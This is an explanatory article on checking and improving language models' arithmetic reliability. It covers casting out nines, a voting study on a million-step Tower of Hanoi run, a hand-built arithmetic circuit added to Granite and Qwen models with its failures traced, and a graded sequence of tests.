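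Casting out nines, an old check on sums, shows how much c can depend on the type of error. It adds up the digits of each number and compares the remainders after division by 9. A single lost carry changes a sum by a power of ten, and every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1, so the check catches every such mistake. Shifting an operand to another column multiplies it by a power of ten, which leaves its remainder unchanged, so the check misses misaligned sums. For example, the misaligned answer 505287 to 48365 + 21637 passes because it and the correct answer, 70002, are both divisible by 9. A similar check with 11 catches this error but would miss a shift of two places.

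### A million steps with voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) combined small steps with voting to complete a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and the model returned a single move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted.

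The effect of voting is easy to calculate if votes are independent. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer is first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The next table assumes that a single answer is wrong 0.2% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle |
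|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 500 | Almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in 250,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than a wrong one at every step. Suppose it chooses the same wrong move 90% of the time in one position. A single call would be right 10% of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three would be right only once in 730. One such position among the million would almost certainly have ruined the run. The run's success is therefore good evidence that errors in this task were mostly occasional slips, at least under these prompts.

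Other tasks may differ. In Raju and Netrapalli's proposed account of errors, the disturbance depends on the input, so repeating a prompt could reproduce it unless the model's written reasoning varied. Bie and colleagues found that errors at close carries (columns that total 9 or 10) look independent from one column to the next. Voting requires repeated attempts at the same column to be independent, which this finding doesn't show.

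A tester can check whether voting would help by running each failed problem 20 more times. If the model usually succeeds, voting should help. If it makes the same mistake every time, voting will return the same mistake, and the tester should look for the inputs that cause it.

The puzzle experiment tested execution, since the prompt contained the rule. Separate calls also kept the context short and free of earlier mistakes, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from voting rather than from splitting up the task.

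### Exact circuits in the weights

A more radical remedy is to write a correct procedure into the network instead of relying on training to find one. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) does this with two small open models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah lengthened their internal vectors and used the extra space for a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. He calculated the circuit's weights without any training.

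The circuit detects a calculation followed by an equals sign, computes the result, and raises the scores of the right tokens. Once it has written the answer, it stops influencing the output. On 1,200 problems, the unmodified Granite and Qwen models got 16% and 47% right. With circuits that wrote one digit per token, each got 1,193 right, or 99.4%.

Sah traced all 14 failures.

| Where the error arose | Granite | Qwen |
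|---|---|---|
| The model added digits after a correct result | 1 | 7 |
| Rounding changed a carry during multiplication | 5 | 0 |
| The circuit didn't recognise the problem | 1 | 0 |

Most of the failures came after the calculation. The Qwen circuit computed all 1,200 results correctly, but in seven cases the language model then added extra digits. For 10 + −8, the circuit produced 2, but the final answer was 20. This happened more often on bare sums than in sentences, where the surrounding text makes it clearer that the number has ended.

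The rounding errors occurred in bfloat16, the 16-bit format. For −348 × 29, one carry was too small, so the answer became −9082 instead of −10092. All five answers were correct in 32-bit arithmetic. For column totals of up to 81, Sah derives a worst-case rounding error of less than 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, and an error of 0.5 is needed to change a carry. In bfloat16 the worst case is 1.43, so correct carries are no longer guaranteed.

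The remaining failure was 99939 − 3, with the first number at the start of the prompt. The network's values are unusually large at that position, and the circuit got the number's length wrong. Adding a symbol before the number fixed the error.

Exact arithmetic could make a model worse at using the result. Granite normally reads and writes up to three digits per token, and it handled the circuit's single-digit tokens poorly. Its accuracy on 60 school mathematics problems dropped from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly failed, the circuit's results were correct but the model misused them, for example by copying 64 as 6.4. A version that wrote ordinary number tokens restored accuracy to 70%. But that version got only 97.1% of the 1,200 sums right, because the model more often added extra digits to bare answers.

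Targeted tests were also more informative than the overall score. On 60 sums with extreme carries or borrows, such as 999999 + 1, this version of Granite got 56 right in bfloat16. Qwen got all 60 right, but with so few problems, its true failure rate on such sums could still be as high as about 5%. The preprint has a single author, so independent replication would be valuable. Its breakdown of the failures is still useful because the circuit's procedure is known, so each error can be traced to recognising the problem, computing the result or passing it on.

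### An order of checks

A test needs a setup fixed in advance, including the prompt, the number format, the method of picking tokens, and whether the model can reason first or run code. The same weights gave different products in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so a result for one setup may not apply to another.

The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. Later checks depend on earlier ones, since there is little point in looking for the cause of a failure before finding where it occurs.

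| Check | Result | What one can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random problems | No failures in N | Failure rate below about 3/N on problems drawn the same way |
| 2. Targeted problems with matched partners | No failures in n of one class | Failure rate below about 3/n for that class |
| 3. Repeated attempts at failed problems | The same error recurs | The error depends on the input, and voting won't remove it |
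| 4. Errors divided by opportunities | Some operands have a higher rate | The model is less reliable on them, for a reason still to be found |
| 5. Longer runs with steps of equal difficulty | The risk of a first error stays level | No sign of decline up to the tested length |
| 6. Planted mistakes in steps that don't use them | New errors become more common | Earlier mistakes cause later ones in this task |
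| 7. Changes to internal values | The answer changes as predicted | The model uses those values on the tested problems |
| 8. Proof about the network as it runs | The proof covers every permitted input | The procedure is exact within those limits |

Someone who only needs correct sums can stop after the second check, or use a program. The third to sixth checks help in choosing a remedy, and the first two have to be repeated after applying it. Only the eighth check, a proof, supports a claim that the model never fails, and it has to cover rounding, recognizing the problem and writing the answer as well as the arithmetic.
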